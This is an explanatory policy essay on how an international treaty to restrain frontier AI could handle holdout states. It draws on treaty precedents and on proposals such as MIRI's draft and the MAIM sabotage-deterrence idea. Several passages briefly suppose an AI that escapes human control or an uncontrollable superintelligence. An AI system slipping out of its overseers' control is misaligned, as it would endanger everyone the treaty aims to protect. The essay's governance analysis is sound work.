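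It is too late to keep many existing models secret. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many with openly released weights. Anyone can download OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That much computation would take 16 H100s ten years.

The draft lets people use these models but caps further training of an existing model at 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for a new one. A holdout could ignore that cap and improve a downloaded model as far as its chips allowed.

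Outsiders can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by training another model on its answers. The parties could reduce this by refusing to serve customers in holdouts, an option Scher and colleagues mention. They could also stop releasing weights and guard them better. None of these steps would require the holdouts' help. But if someone took stolen weights to a holdout, the parties would need that country's government to seize the copies, and other people might already have them. A ban on releasing weights would therefore protect more models if the leading countries adopted it before negotiating the rest of the regime.

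## What would bring holdouts in, or stop them?

The parties to a restraint regime can't close a laboratory on a holdout's territory themselves without attacking it. They have to win over the holdout's government, pressure it or use force, and what works will depend on why it stayed out.

### Four reasons to stay out

Some governments would stay out because they doubt the danger. Evidence could persuade them, especially if their own scientists could help test the most capable models. Scher and colleagues expect other countries to sign once they understand the risks better. That may be optimistic, since experts who have seen the same evidence still disagree. If a government remains unconvinced, the parties could offer it benefits worth at least as much as what it gives up.

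Other governments would accept that the danger is real but want somebody else to bear the burden of preventing it. More evidence won't change their minds, but a larger penalty for staying out might. In the ten-state example, any penalty greater than what a state would lose on net by joining was enough. Some small states may look like free riders when they can't afford to take part. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which produced the Scher draft, expects the cost of monitoring other countries to deter small states most, because they have smaller economies and less developed intelligence services. Sharing that cost would do more to help them join than a penalty would.

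A government that hopes to win the race to superintelligence while the treaty holds back its rivals is much harder to sway. Suppose it values having superintelligence at 100 units and thinks it has a 10% chance of building it if nobody interferes. Trying is worth 10 units, so a penalty of 3 won't deter it. If a chip embargo and the threat of sabotage cut its chance to 2%, trying is worth only 2 units, and the same penalty would deter it.

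Finally, a government might agree with the rules but object to who makes them. In the Scher draft, amendments take effect once the Executive Council agrees, and the council starts with two members, the United States and China. Those two could therefore change every other party's obligations without giving the others a vote. The other parties could send recommendations, which the council could ignore, and attend a review conference every three years. India or France might refuse to sign on those terms, and penalties for staying out would only strengthen their objection.

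*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, offers other countries more of a say. Each party has one vote in a conference that meets at least once a year, and a council of 15 decides most matters by majority. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and the conference elects the other ten from different regions. But any eight members could order an inspection of an American or Chinese site over both countries' objections, so the United States might reject terms that would attract India.

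A state can also follow the rules without signing. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections of its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for Taiwan's chip factories.

### Rewards and penalties in MIRI's draft

A common objection to a pause is that countries outside it would keep developing AI. The MIRI Technical Governance Team concedes that a partial pause would slow careful developers while careless ones continued. It argues that a coalition controlling chips, factories and cloud services could make staying out expensive and forbidden projects slow and easy to find.

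The main reward for joining would be supervised access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses. A small share of the world's computing capacity might be enough. If the world has about 31 million H100-equivalents, 1% would be 310,000, or about 13 times the capacity of Germany's Jupiter supercomputer. A halt to frontier training would free many more. Richer members would also give poorer ones technical help and pay part of their costs. The founders would do most of the monitoring in the early years, when there are many outsiders to watch and few members to share the work.

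The penalties begin with a ban on importing AI services from non-parties. Without it, companies outside the regime could save money by ignoring its rules and undercut companies inside it. Companies in undecided countries would then have a reason to lobby against joining. An import ban should work fairly well against a holdout whose AI companies need foreign customers, but not against a military project, which has no customers to lose.

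Members would also not sell AI chips, chipmaking equipment or some raw materials to non-members. If that failed, members could restrict other trade, freeze assets and refuse visas. The MIRI team thinks this pressure would be strong because most countries with many advanced chips depend on trade with the United States, China or both. That is a good reason to include both countries in the regime, since a holdout could turn to whichever one stayed out, as Russia turned to China after Western countries imposed sanctions in 2022.

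### Protective actions

If these measures fail, the Scher draft allows what it calls protective actions. A party with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, or was about to start, could sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize chips, or disable or destroy a data centre. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try milder measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

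The draft sets limits on such attacks. The attacker would have to state publicly which activities it was targeting and when it would stop. It could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government, and it would have to stop once the coalition verified that the threat was gone. The other parties would promise not to retaliate. Other agreements leave all this unsaid, but Scher and colleagues write it into the treaty because they think a threat deters better when everyone knows about it.

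A single party could attack without asking permission, and the Executive Council would review the attack afterwards. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against its own attack. The parties also promise not to retaliate, but a holdout and its allies outside the regime would have made no such promise.

### States that leave

A state that leaves the regime could be more dangerous than one that never joined. The members would probably include most countries with large stocks of chips, and their chips would already be in working data centres. A former member would also know how the inspectors worked.

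The draft therefore discourages withdrawal. A party may withdraw if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, which is standard wording in arms control treaties. But during the 12-month notice period, it must send its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to places the council approves, or permanently disable them. After leaving, it could still face protective actions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go further than the earlier withdrawal clauses they found.

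The regime's terms might discourage some states from joining. Members would refuse to sell chips to a country that never joined, but they could remove the chips it already had only by force. A country that joined and later left would have to give up its chips. A government with a large stock of chips and doubts about the treaty might therefore prefer never to sign.

A notice period also works only if the departing state respects it. North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it took effect. When it left in 2003, it claimed it owed only one more day's notice.

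Finke (July 2026) worries more about a holdout catching up while the parties still have to hold back. He bases his four-month notice period on how fast a country outside his pact of NATO members and China could build a data centre. He assumes the treaty's limit is roughly what one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run today. The fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months, but Finke uses the fastest completed build of a frontier facility, which took about four. A party that gave notice when construction began could resume development when the data centre was finished.

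Four months' notice is fairly short for a treaty, but about 28% of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied in 2010 had shorter notice periods. For Finke's purpose, it may be too long. If the parties discovered the site two months late, they would have to hold back for two months after it opened. And under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, as in MIRI's draft, the holdout would need only about 290 H100s, which it could probably install in an existing building within weeks. Finke notes that his calculation assumes the parties can't reliably prevent or predict a holdout's growth in computing power. Good chip tracking would give them more warning.

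Under MIRI's draft, parties would stay in the regime and stop a holdout's project, while under Finke's proposal they could leave and try to stay ahead of it, which would probably end the regime. In 2002, the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, its 30-year-old pact with Moscow to limit missile defences, partly because it feared attacks from outsiders. President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered protection against terrorists and "rogue" states.

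### Deterrence without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how the threat of sabotage could restrain states that have signed no agreement. If a rival builds superintelligence and loses control of it, every other state's survival is at risk. If the rival keeps control, it gains more power than the others can safely accept. In either case, the other states would rather disable the project than wait. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to race, so it may hold back. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

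MAIM depends less on a holdout's consent than on other states' ability to detect its project and damage it. As few as two states could pose this threat if they watched each other and everyone else. A small country with one large data centre would be an easy target.

Barnett and Scher doubt that this arrangement would stay stable. They think AI projects are probably visible and vulnerable enough today for rival governments to monitor and sabotage, because frontier training takes many thousands of chips, but that could change. Security would also have to be strong enough to keep AI models from terrorists, yet weak enough to allow this monitoring and sabotage.

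A defender of MAIM could reply that deterrence doesn't require perfect detection. A government may hold back if it thinks it will probably lose a project worth billions. But if it believes superintelligence is worth the risk, the threat won't deter it, and the sabotage has to keep working. If attacks have a 90% chance of holding a project back in any one year, the chance that they succeed ten years in a row is only about 35%.

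Sabotage could also start a war. Barnett and Scher, who favour a coordinated halt, rate the risk of war as high in a world that relies on threats of sabotage and low under a halt. These ratings are their own judgements. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a range of attacks that begins with covert cyberattacks, and they recommend building data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. Stuxnet is some evidence that states can tolerate covert attacks. This computer worm, reportedly made by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010 without causing a war.

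Holdouts with nuclear weapons would be harder to stop. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states would be outside a pact between the United States and China, and three of them, Britain, France and India, have or plan large data centres. None of them would be likely to start a nuclear war over a damaged data centre, and after a covert attack they might not know whom to blame. But the attacker would have to be very sure that they wouldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons. Refusing to sell them chips is safer, but they would keep the chips they already have.

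### North Korea and Iran as precedents

North Korea is weak evidence that penalties work, though the MIRI Technical Governance Team calls it and Iran good examples of how the world can deal with countries that seek dangerous technology. The UN Security Council did not impose the sanctions that Scher and colleagues cite until North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, more than three years after leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the consequences were not enough to stop the programme. China voted for the sanctions but still accounts for nearly all of North Korea's trade. It might enforce an AI embargo more strictly if it feared superintelligence.

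The world could live with that failure because one more nuclear-armed state didn't make everyone else's restraint useless. If a holdout built an uncontrollable superintelligence, sanctions imposed afterwards would achieve nothing.

Iran's case shows that rewards can persuade a country to accept limits, but that they are easily lost. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, and the UN lifted most of its sanctions in return. Iran was complying when the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions. By June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

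Israel and the United States then bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged its known enrichment plants, probably setting the programme back. But Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites, and the IAEA no longer knows what happened to the uranium, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and attackers hit nuclear facilities again. In September, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

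The timing of the first attack could also discourage other governments from declaring their sites. Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The bombing started on the day of the planned visit. As of November 2026, the agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. MIRI's draft would have states declare their large chip clusters and move them into fewer places, partly so that others could disable them more easily. Some governments might think this would give attackers a list of targets.

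Iran may soon leave the treaty. Its legislators were debating withdrawal in mid-November (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). Ten days later, the head of parliament's national security committee said parliament was ready to pass the necessary law quickly once the leadership decided to withdraw (Parlamentskaya Gazeta, *Fars*, 2026). Iran has also raised the prospect of enriching uranium to weapons-grade 90% (Stephen N R, *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*).

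Under MIRI's draft, an attack ends once the coalition can verify that the threat is gone, which nobody can do in Iran. The draft also forbids using an attack to overthrow a government, but regime change was one of America's reasons for the 2026 war, and the first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader. A treaty could state the limits more clearly, but it would still depend on the attacker to respect them.

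Scher and colleagues also cite Iraq, where bombing again ended inspections. The inspectors left just before American and British air strikes in December 1998 and didn't return until late 2002. In 2003, the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist. Governments acting on poor information about a secret AI project could make the same mistake.

Attacks on AI projects might do more lasting damage than attacks on Iran's nuclear programme. A country can hide 440 kilograms of uranium in a tunnel, but 100,000 H100s are harder to hide because they need about 175 megawatts of power and a lot of cooling. If the chipmaking countries belonged to the regime, the holdout couldn't replace the chips it lost. But copies of its models and training methods would survive, and it would need fewer chips each year to continue.

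### How many willing states does coercion save?

Most kinds of pressure need willing participants of their own.

| Measure | Whose help it needs | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on importing AI services | The holdout's main customers | Government projects with no foreign sales |
| Denial of chips | Every supplier at one stage of production | Chips the holdout already has |
| UN sanctions | Nine of the Security Council's 15 members, with no veto from the permanent five | Holdouts that have a veto or an ally with one |
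| Cyber sabotage | One capable state | Hidden or well-protected projects |
| Military strikes | One capable state, often with bases or airspace elsewhere | Nuclear-armed holdouts |

Coercion can replace consent when a holdout is weak or depends on trade. The United Arab Emirates plans five gigawatts of data centres, but it relies on foreign chips and has no nuclear weapons, so the United States and China could probably stop it from building frontier AI if they were determined and acted together. France and Britain, however, could veto UN sanctions, and no one could safely bomb either of them or India. The willing group therefore has to include every capable state that the others can't force to comply, along with enough states to put pressure on the rest.

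Coercion also has costs that a count of members leaves out. The American Defense Department estimated in November that the 2026 war had cost it $48.3 billion. At the Supermicro prices of about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, that would have bought nearly 2.7 million H100-equivalents, or 100,000 for each of 26 countries. Iran also fired missiles and drones at American allies in the region, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz raised fuel prices around the world. Rewarding doubters and poor countries could cost far less than a war, though paying one holdout may encourage others to ask for money, and a government set on winning may refuse any offer.

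Both rewards and threats have to last as long as the regime does. The United States abandoned its 2015 deal with Iran in less than three years, after a change of president. A ten-year halt would need American support through at least three presidential terms.

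## What did treaties with nearly universal membership gain from their breadth?

If nearly every state joined a restraint regime, the parties would have few holdouts left to pay, sanction or attack. Developers would also have fewer places to go, though a company needs only one country to take it in to escape a ban. If 180 of the world's 195 countries prohibited large training runs, a company could still choose among the other 15, and it would look for the one with the most electricity and the weakest rules. The last few countries to join might therefore reduce leakage more than the first hundred did, provided they had something a developer could use.

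Inspectors need permission to enter a country, and a universal treaty would give it to them almost everywhere in advance. A government that had to open a suspicious building could not easily complain that others had singled it out. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* gives the example of North Korea, which called the IAEA a tool of the United States. Few governments took this seriously, because the agency had built a reputation by working with so many countries.

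Breadth can also make penalties more acceptable. When Britain brought climate change to the UN Security Council, many countries without a seat were angry because they wanted the issue to stay with the General Assembly, where each has one vote (Barrett 2008, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*). Sanctions over AI imposed by two or six governments might provoke the same reaction. A state that broke a rule it had accepted along with 190 others would have fewer defenders, and some of its own companies might object. Operators of nuclear power plants, for example, have a reason to press their governments to obey the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since a breach could disrupt their business.

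All of this assumes that a broad treaty can hold the states most tempted to break it, which the record only partly supports.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in March 1970, after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states had ratified it. It lets the five countries that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep theirs, and those countries promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members gave up nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA inspections in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear technology. According to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*, Argentina called this "the disarmament of the disarmed". Argentina stayed out until 1995. A treaty that froze AI development would face the same complaint from countries that are behind.

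France and China, two of the five permitted nuclear powers, did not join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. They already had the bomb, so the treaty mainly required them not to help other countries get it. China's absence mattered because China reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb design in the early 1980s.

The NPT now has about 190 members, or about 97% of the world's countries. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined, and North Korea withdrew in 2003. All of these except South Sudan have nuclear weapons. Despite the treaty's breadth, every nuclear-armed state is either outside it or allowed under it to have nuclear weapons.

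The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may have limited the number of countries with nuclear weapons. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Four had them then, and nine do now. But Kennedy may have overestimated how many governments wanted the bomb, and those that didn't want it had little reason to stay out of the treaty.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews attempts to separate the treaty's effect from this self-selection. Six of 13 statistical studies linked membership to less proliferation, while the other seven found mixed results or no significant link. In the study the review rates most highly, published in 2016, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, then compared members with similar non-members. The yearly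 chance of pursuing nuclear weapons was 1.14% for members and 6.65% for non-members.

The true effect is probably smaller. Governments that want nuclear weapons hide it, so the two groups may have differed in ways the study couldn't measure. But CSIS notes that those differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result, so the treaty probably held some countries back.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's inspections were weaker than its broad membership suggests. Iraq, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Syria all pursued secret nuclear work as members, and Iraq may have been less than a year from its first test when the 1991 Gulf War stopped it. The IAEA then began searching for sites that governments hadn't declared, and in 1997 it approved an Additional Protocol with stronger inspection rights. Accepting the protocol is voluntary, and more than 130 countries have done so. An AI treaty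 would do better to include strong inspection rights from the start, because later additions may bind only the members that agree to them.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required rich countries to halve their production and consumption of CFCs, and the parties later agreed to phase them out.

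Under UNEP's *Article 16*, the protocol could take effect only after at least 11 states had ratified it and those states together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) lists 20 countries and regions, of whose total consumption the United States accounted for 32%, the European Community 30% and Japan 12%. Those three and a few others could therefore bring the treaty into force, but without the United States, nearly everyone else would have had to ratify. It took effect in January 1989, less than 16 months after governments adopted it.

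From 1990, parties to the Montreal Protocol could not import CFCs from non-parties, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. They also banned imports of some products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-party could avoid these bans by showing that it obeyed the protocol's limits.

South Korea shows how the threat worked. It could probably have made all the CFCs it needed, but it exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989. Factories used CFCs to clean electronic parts, and the protocol allowed for a future ban on goods made with CFCs, even if the goods contained none. This was probably the threat that worried Korean exporters most. South Korea joined in 1992. A year later, the parties decided that such a ban was impractical, because detecting traces of the chemicals would cost more than it was worth.

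The trade measures grew stronger with each new member. An outsider can manage without customers who buy 30% of its exports, but not without those who buy 98%. By 1997, only 24 countries remained outside. They held about 2% of the world's population and included no large producer or consumer. Barrett writes that the parties never had to impose the trade ban, because the threat was enough.

The threat did not work on everyone. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, points out that China and India could make their own CFCs and might have formed a separate trading bloc with other outsiders. Both wanted money, and in 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund to cover poorer countries' costs, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined soon afterwards and India in 1992. Developing countries also got ten more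 years than rich ones to meet each target.

These concessions had drawbacks. Between 1986 and 1994, China's consumption of CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals, nearly doubled, and India's almost tripled. But their combined increase offset only about 6% of the cuts by the United States, Europe and Japan. Because some countries could still make CFCs legally, smugglers could pass off illegal shipments as legal. The OECD estimated this trade at 20,000 tonnes a year. China also applied for money to convert one halon plant while building others, until the fund's managers changed the rules.

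The Montreal Protocol avoided the usual problem with large memberships, which is that any member can block a change. A two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the new limits bind even the states that voted against them. In practice the parties have decided by consensus, but a lone objector knows it can be outvoted. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. An AI treaty could use the same division, letting a majority lower the limit on training runs every year but requiring ratification for new kinds of restriction.

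The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-parties would be harder to copy for AI. A customer can't tell from a chatbot's answers whether its developer broke the training limit, just as customs officers couldn't tell whether a factory had cleaned a circuit board with CFCs. MIRI's draft avoids this problem by banning all AI services from non-parties.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons. It took effect in 1975, after 22 states had ratified it, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. It now has 189 parties, according to Finke. The convention has no inspectors, but a party that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

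The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, then expanded its own biological weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1992, the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed.

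The Soviet Union helped found the Biological Weapons Convention, yet it ran a secret bioweapons programme for almost 20 years. Western governments learned the programme's true scale mainly from defectors, and adding another hundred members to the convention would not have exposed it. A secret AI project inside a large country might need only a few years.

Breadth was not the original reason for leaving out inspectors. Moscow had long resisted foreign inspections, and Washington had already given up its own germ weapons in 1969, so it had little to lose from a treaty without inspectors. The parties later spent more than six years negotiating an inspection agreement by consensus, but the talks failed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, and the parties have not agreed on one since.

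The Biological Weapons Convention seems to have created a norm against germ weapons. The United States accuses Russia and North Korea of violating it, and Russia accuses the United States, but all three deny the accusations. Governments evidently think that admitting to germ weapons would harm them. But the convention has no inspectors, so a false denial carries little risk.

### The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty

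The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests that the 1963 treaty did not ban. It has far better monitoring than the Biological Weapons Convention, but it has never entered into force.

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty can't enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that these are the members of the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, that had nuclear power or research reactors. The list was meant to bind India, Israel and Pakistan along with the five permitted nuclear powers. India objected to the pressure this rule put on it to join, and it blocked consensus in Geneva. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

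In July 2026 Tonga became the 179th state to ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, according to CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). This brought the treaty no closer to taking effect, because that requires ratification by 44 named states, and Tonga is not one of them. Only 35 of the 44 have ratified, according to a 2025 declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The nine missing are China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

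Requiring everyone to join makes sense for a weakest-link problem, in which restraint is useless if one capable state refuses. Nuclear testing is not such a problem, because a ban among 35 countries would still have been worth having. The threshold therefore gave nine governments a largely unnecessary veto.

Although the treaty isn't in force, it has produced a working monitoring system. It provides for a network of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries to detect explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 293 stations in certified working order. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. A small group of countries would have struggled to place instruments so widely, so the network is a clear gain from broad membership. But inspectors can't visit a suspected test site until the treaty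 is in force.

Since 1996 only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested nuclear weapons, and none has done so since 2017. But norms can weaken, and in late 2025 the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). President Trump accused Russia and China of already testing, but both countries deny this.

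### Choosing a threshold

| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Time until it took effect | Main price of breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | 3 named states and 40 others | 20 months | Unequal rules; optional stronger inspections |
| Montreal Protocol | 11 states with two-thirds of consumption | under 16 months | Payments and a ten-year delay for poorer countries |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 named states and 19 others | 3 years | Consensus needed to add inspections |
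| Comprehensive Test Ban | 44 named states | not in force after 30 years | A veto for each of the 44 |

The first three treaties came into force quickly because they required only a few important states to join. The Montreal Protocol measured importance by consumption, and the obvious equivalent for AI is computing power. But the United States has about 72% of the world's AI compute, so it could meet a two-thirds threshold by itself and, with any ten other countries, bring the treaty into force without China. To guarantee China's participation, the threshold would have to be above 90%, and other countries with a combined 10% could then block the treaty too. A treaty could avoid this by requiring the United States, China and a modest number of other countries to join, much as the NPT required three named states and a number of others.

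Thresholds based on shares can also give bargaining power to mid-sized states whose ratification is needed to reach them. To take effect, the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, needed ratification by industrialised countries with 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions. When the United States, with more than a third, pulled out in 2001, the treaty needed nearly all the other large emitters. Barrett reports that Canada and Japan then demanded and got generous credit for the carbon their forests absorb. These concessions brought in members but reduced what the treaty required of them.

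A rule like the test ban's would be the riskiest choice. Suppose an AI treaty required ratification by all 32 countries that Oxford researchers found to have suitable data centres. If their decisions were independent, each country would need about a 98% chance of ratifying for the treaty to have even odds of taking effect.

### Small groups inside large treaties

The broad treaties that took effect began with small groups. The United States and the Soviet Union presented the main drafts of both the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention. The Montreal Protocol started with the main producers and reached universal ratification in 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. The paper recommends that other treaties begin with key partners and expand.

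The NPT also still depends on a small group, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which uses the treaty's inspections to decide who may buy nuclear supplies. Countries that refuse inspections lose access to most of the market. In Brookings' *Experts assess the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, the former American official Robert Einhorn credits the treaty's success to a combination of a norm, export controls, inspections and the threat of sanctions. It is therefore hard to say how much the treaty's breadth achieved by itself. The same is true of the Montreal Protocol, whose trade ban was effective because the founders included the largest markets.

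Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would similarly combine a supplier club with a wider regime. But an AI treaty would have to reach full membership faster than the Montreal Protocol did. The last 24 countries outside the Protocol took 12 years to join, which did little harm because they used so few of the chemicals it controls. A country with few AI chips might not stay harmless outside a treaty for that long, because the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling.

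## Could countries without frontier AI start the regime?

Most plans for a restraint regime need the United States, China or both at the start. In late 2025, two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, published a plan that needs neither. Middle powers would form a coalition, put countries outside it at a growing disadvantage, and keep recruiting until both superpowers had reason to join.

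### The Vassal's Wager

The plan is a response to what its authors expect to happen to middle powers without it. Their earlier paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, assumes that AI will eventually do most AI research. The country with the best AI would then also improve its AI fastest, and its lead would grow until it could overpower everyone else. They expect a race between superpowers to end in such a victory, in humans losing control of AI, or in war, if the country falling behind attacks while it still can.

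A middle power has little chance of winning this race and can't stop either superpower alone. It could ally itself with one of them, a strategy the paper calls a "Vassal's Wager". The wager succeeds only if the ally wins, keeps control of its AI, avoids a devastating war and then treats its partner well. If the first has a 50% chance and each of the others 70%, the wager has about a 17% chance of success. Even then, the middle power could do nothing if the winner later stopped respecting its sovereignty.

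Forethought, a research organisation, recommends a more demanding version of the bet. Britain, Japan, South Korea and similar countries would help the United States beat China in exchange for guarantees, which they would secure while it still needs their help. The weakness is that once the United States had superintelligence, it would no longer need these countries, and they could not enforce the guarantees.

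### Trade limits, sanctions and force

The coalition would borrow its basic rules, such as the limits on training, chips and research in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and add a way to pressure outsiders into accepting them. Members would stop selling AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. They would also agree in advance on red lines for dangerous research and a penalty for crossing each one. The penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation.

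All members would impose each penalty at the same time. An outsider would know which penalty to expect before it crossed a line, and if it retaliated, the members would share the damage.

The members' last resort is force. They would declare that the most dangerous AI research is an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, which would let them claim a right of self-defence. The UN Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", so the target would certainly dispute the claim. The two superpowers would be the most likely targets, whereas under MIRI's draft, which also permits attacks, they would be the most likely attackers.

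Some possible members, such as France and India, have nuclear weapons. But a nuclear threat is poorly suited to this purpose, because a government can't carry it out in small steps and would struggle to say exactly which training run would trigger it.

The import restrictions would also work differently from those in MIRI's draft, which mainly hurt companies in holdout countries. At first, every leading AI company would be outside the middle powers' coalition. Members that banned those companies' services would deprive their own businesses and citizens of the best American and Chinese models. Mistral would gain customers, but it couldn't offer them models as good.

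### Who makes up 20%?

The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Before then, signing would have few downsides for a government. Each signatory could show the others that it was willing to take part, without provoking a superpower before the group had any leverage. The 20% threshold is meant to be high enough to put real pressure on a superpower and low enough to reach without one.

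Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026* uses International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts from October 2025, which put world GDP at $123.6 trillion. The coalition's members would therefore need a combined GDP of about $24.7 trillion and a combined population of roughly 1.66 billion, out of 8.3 billion people worldwide. The table applies the same forecasts and approximate populations to several possible groups.

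| Group | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Takes effect? | Chip chokepoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 18% | 5% | no | lithography machines |
| EU and India | 22% | 23% | yes | lithography machines |
| EU, India and Japan | 25% | 25% | yes | the same, plus materials and equipment |
| EU, India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil | 29% | 28% | yes | the same, plus much of the memory |
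| The same without India | 25% | 10% | no | the same |
| The same without the EU | 11% | 22% | no | materials, equipment and memory |
| EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia | 30% | 9% | no | lithography machines, materials, equipment and memory |

The EU and India could therefore start the agreement alone. India is the hardest member to replace, because it has about 18% of the world's people. The rich democracies in the last row have far more money than the agreement requires but less than half the required population. If India stayed out, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Brazil could reach 20% of the world's population by adding Indonesia, Nigeria, Pakistan and Mexico, but that coalition would be much harder to organise.

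If EU members are counted separately, the smallest qualifying group has six states: Germany, India, Japan, Britain, France and Italy. Together they have 20.06% of world GDP in the October forecasts. In April 2026 the IMF put India's GDP at $4.15 trillion, according to Upstox, down from $4.51 trillion in October. That would probably leave the six just short of qualifying. Germany, France and Italy also make most of their trade policy through the EU, so they couldn't easily restrict imports without the other 24 members.

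The thresholds measure the size of a coalition's markets, which has little to do with its control over chips. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have about 6% of the world's GDP and 2% of its people, but they could disrupt chip production far more than the EU and India could without Japan and South Korea. India and Brazil make the coalition larger and more legitimate but don't add a chokepoint.

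Even the largest qualifying group in the table couldn't completely cut off the United States' chip supply. The group lacks Taiwan's processor factories, the United States has its own memory chip maker, and a Dutch embargo would affect only new factories. By the plan's estimate, superpowers could build their own supply chains within a handful of years, so denying them chips would mostly just delay them.

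### When would a superpower switch sides?

The authors expect the coalition to attract more members as it grows, because each new member increases the disadvantages of staying out. They argue that one superpower could eventually badly weaken the other by joining, leaving it as the last holdout, isolated from nearly everyone else.

A coalition of the EU, India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil would have much more economic weight if China or the United States joined. Together they produce about 39% of the world's GDP outside the United States, and adding China would raise that to 61%. If China were the holdout instead, adding the United States would raise the coalition's share of GDP outside China from 35% to 66%.

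Whether that is enough depends on what each superpower expects from the race. Suppose each values winning at 100, a halt by both at 60, and defeat or catastrophe at 0. If both race, each has a 40% chance of winning, with a 20% chance of catastrophe, so racing is worth 40 to each. If one stops, the other's chance of winning rises to 80%. Without a coalition, each does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer a joint halt to a race.

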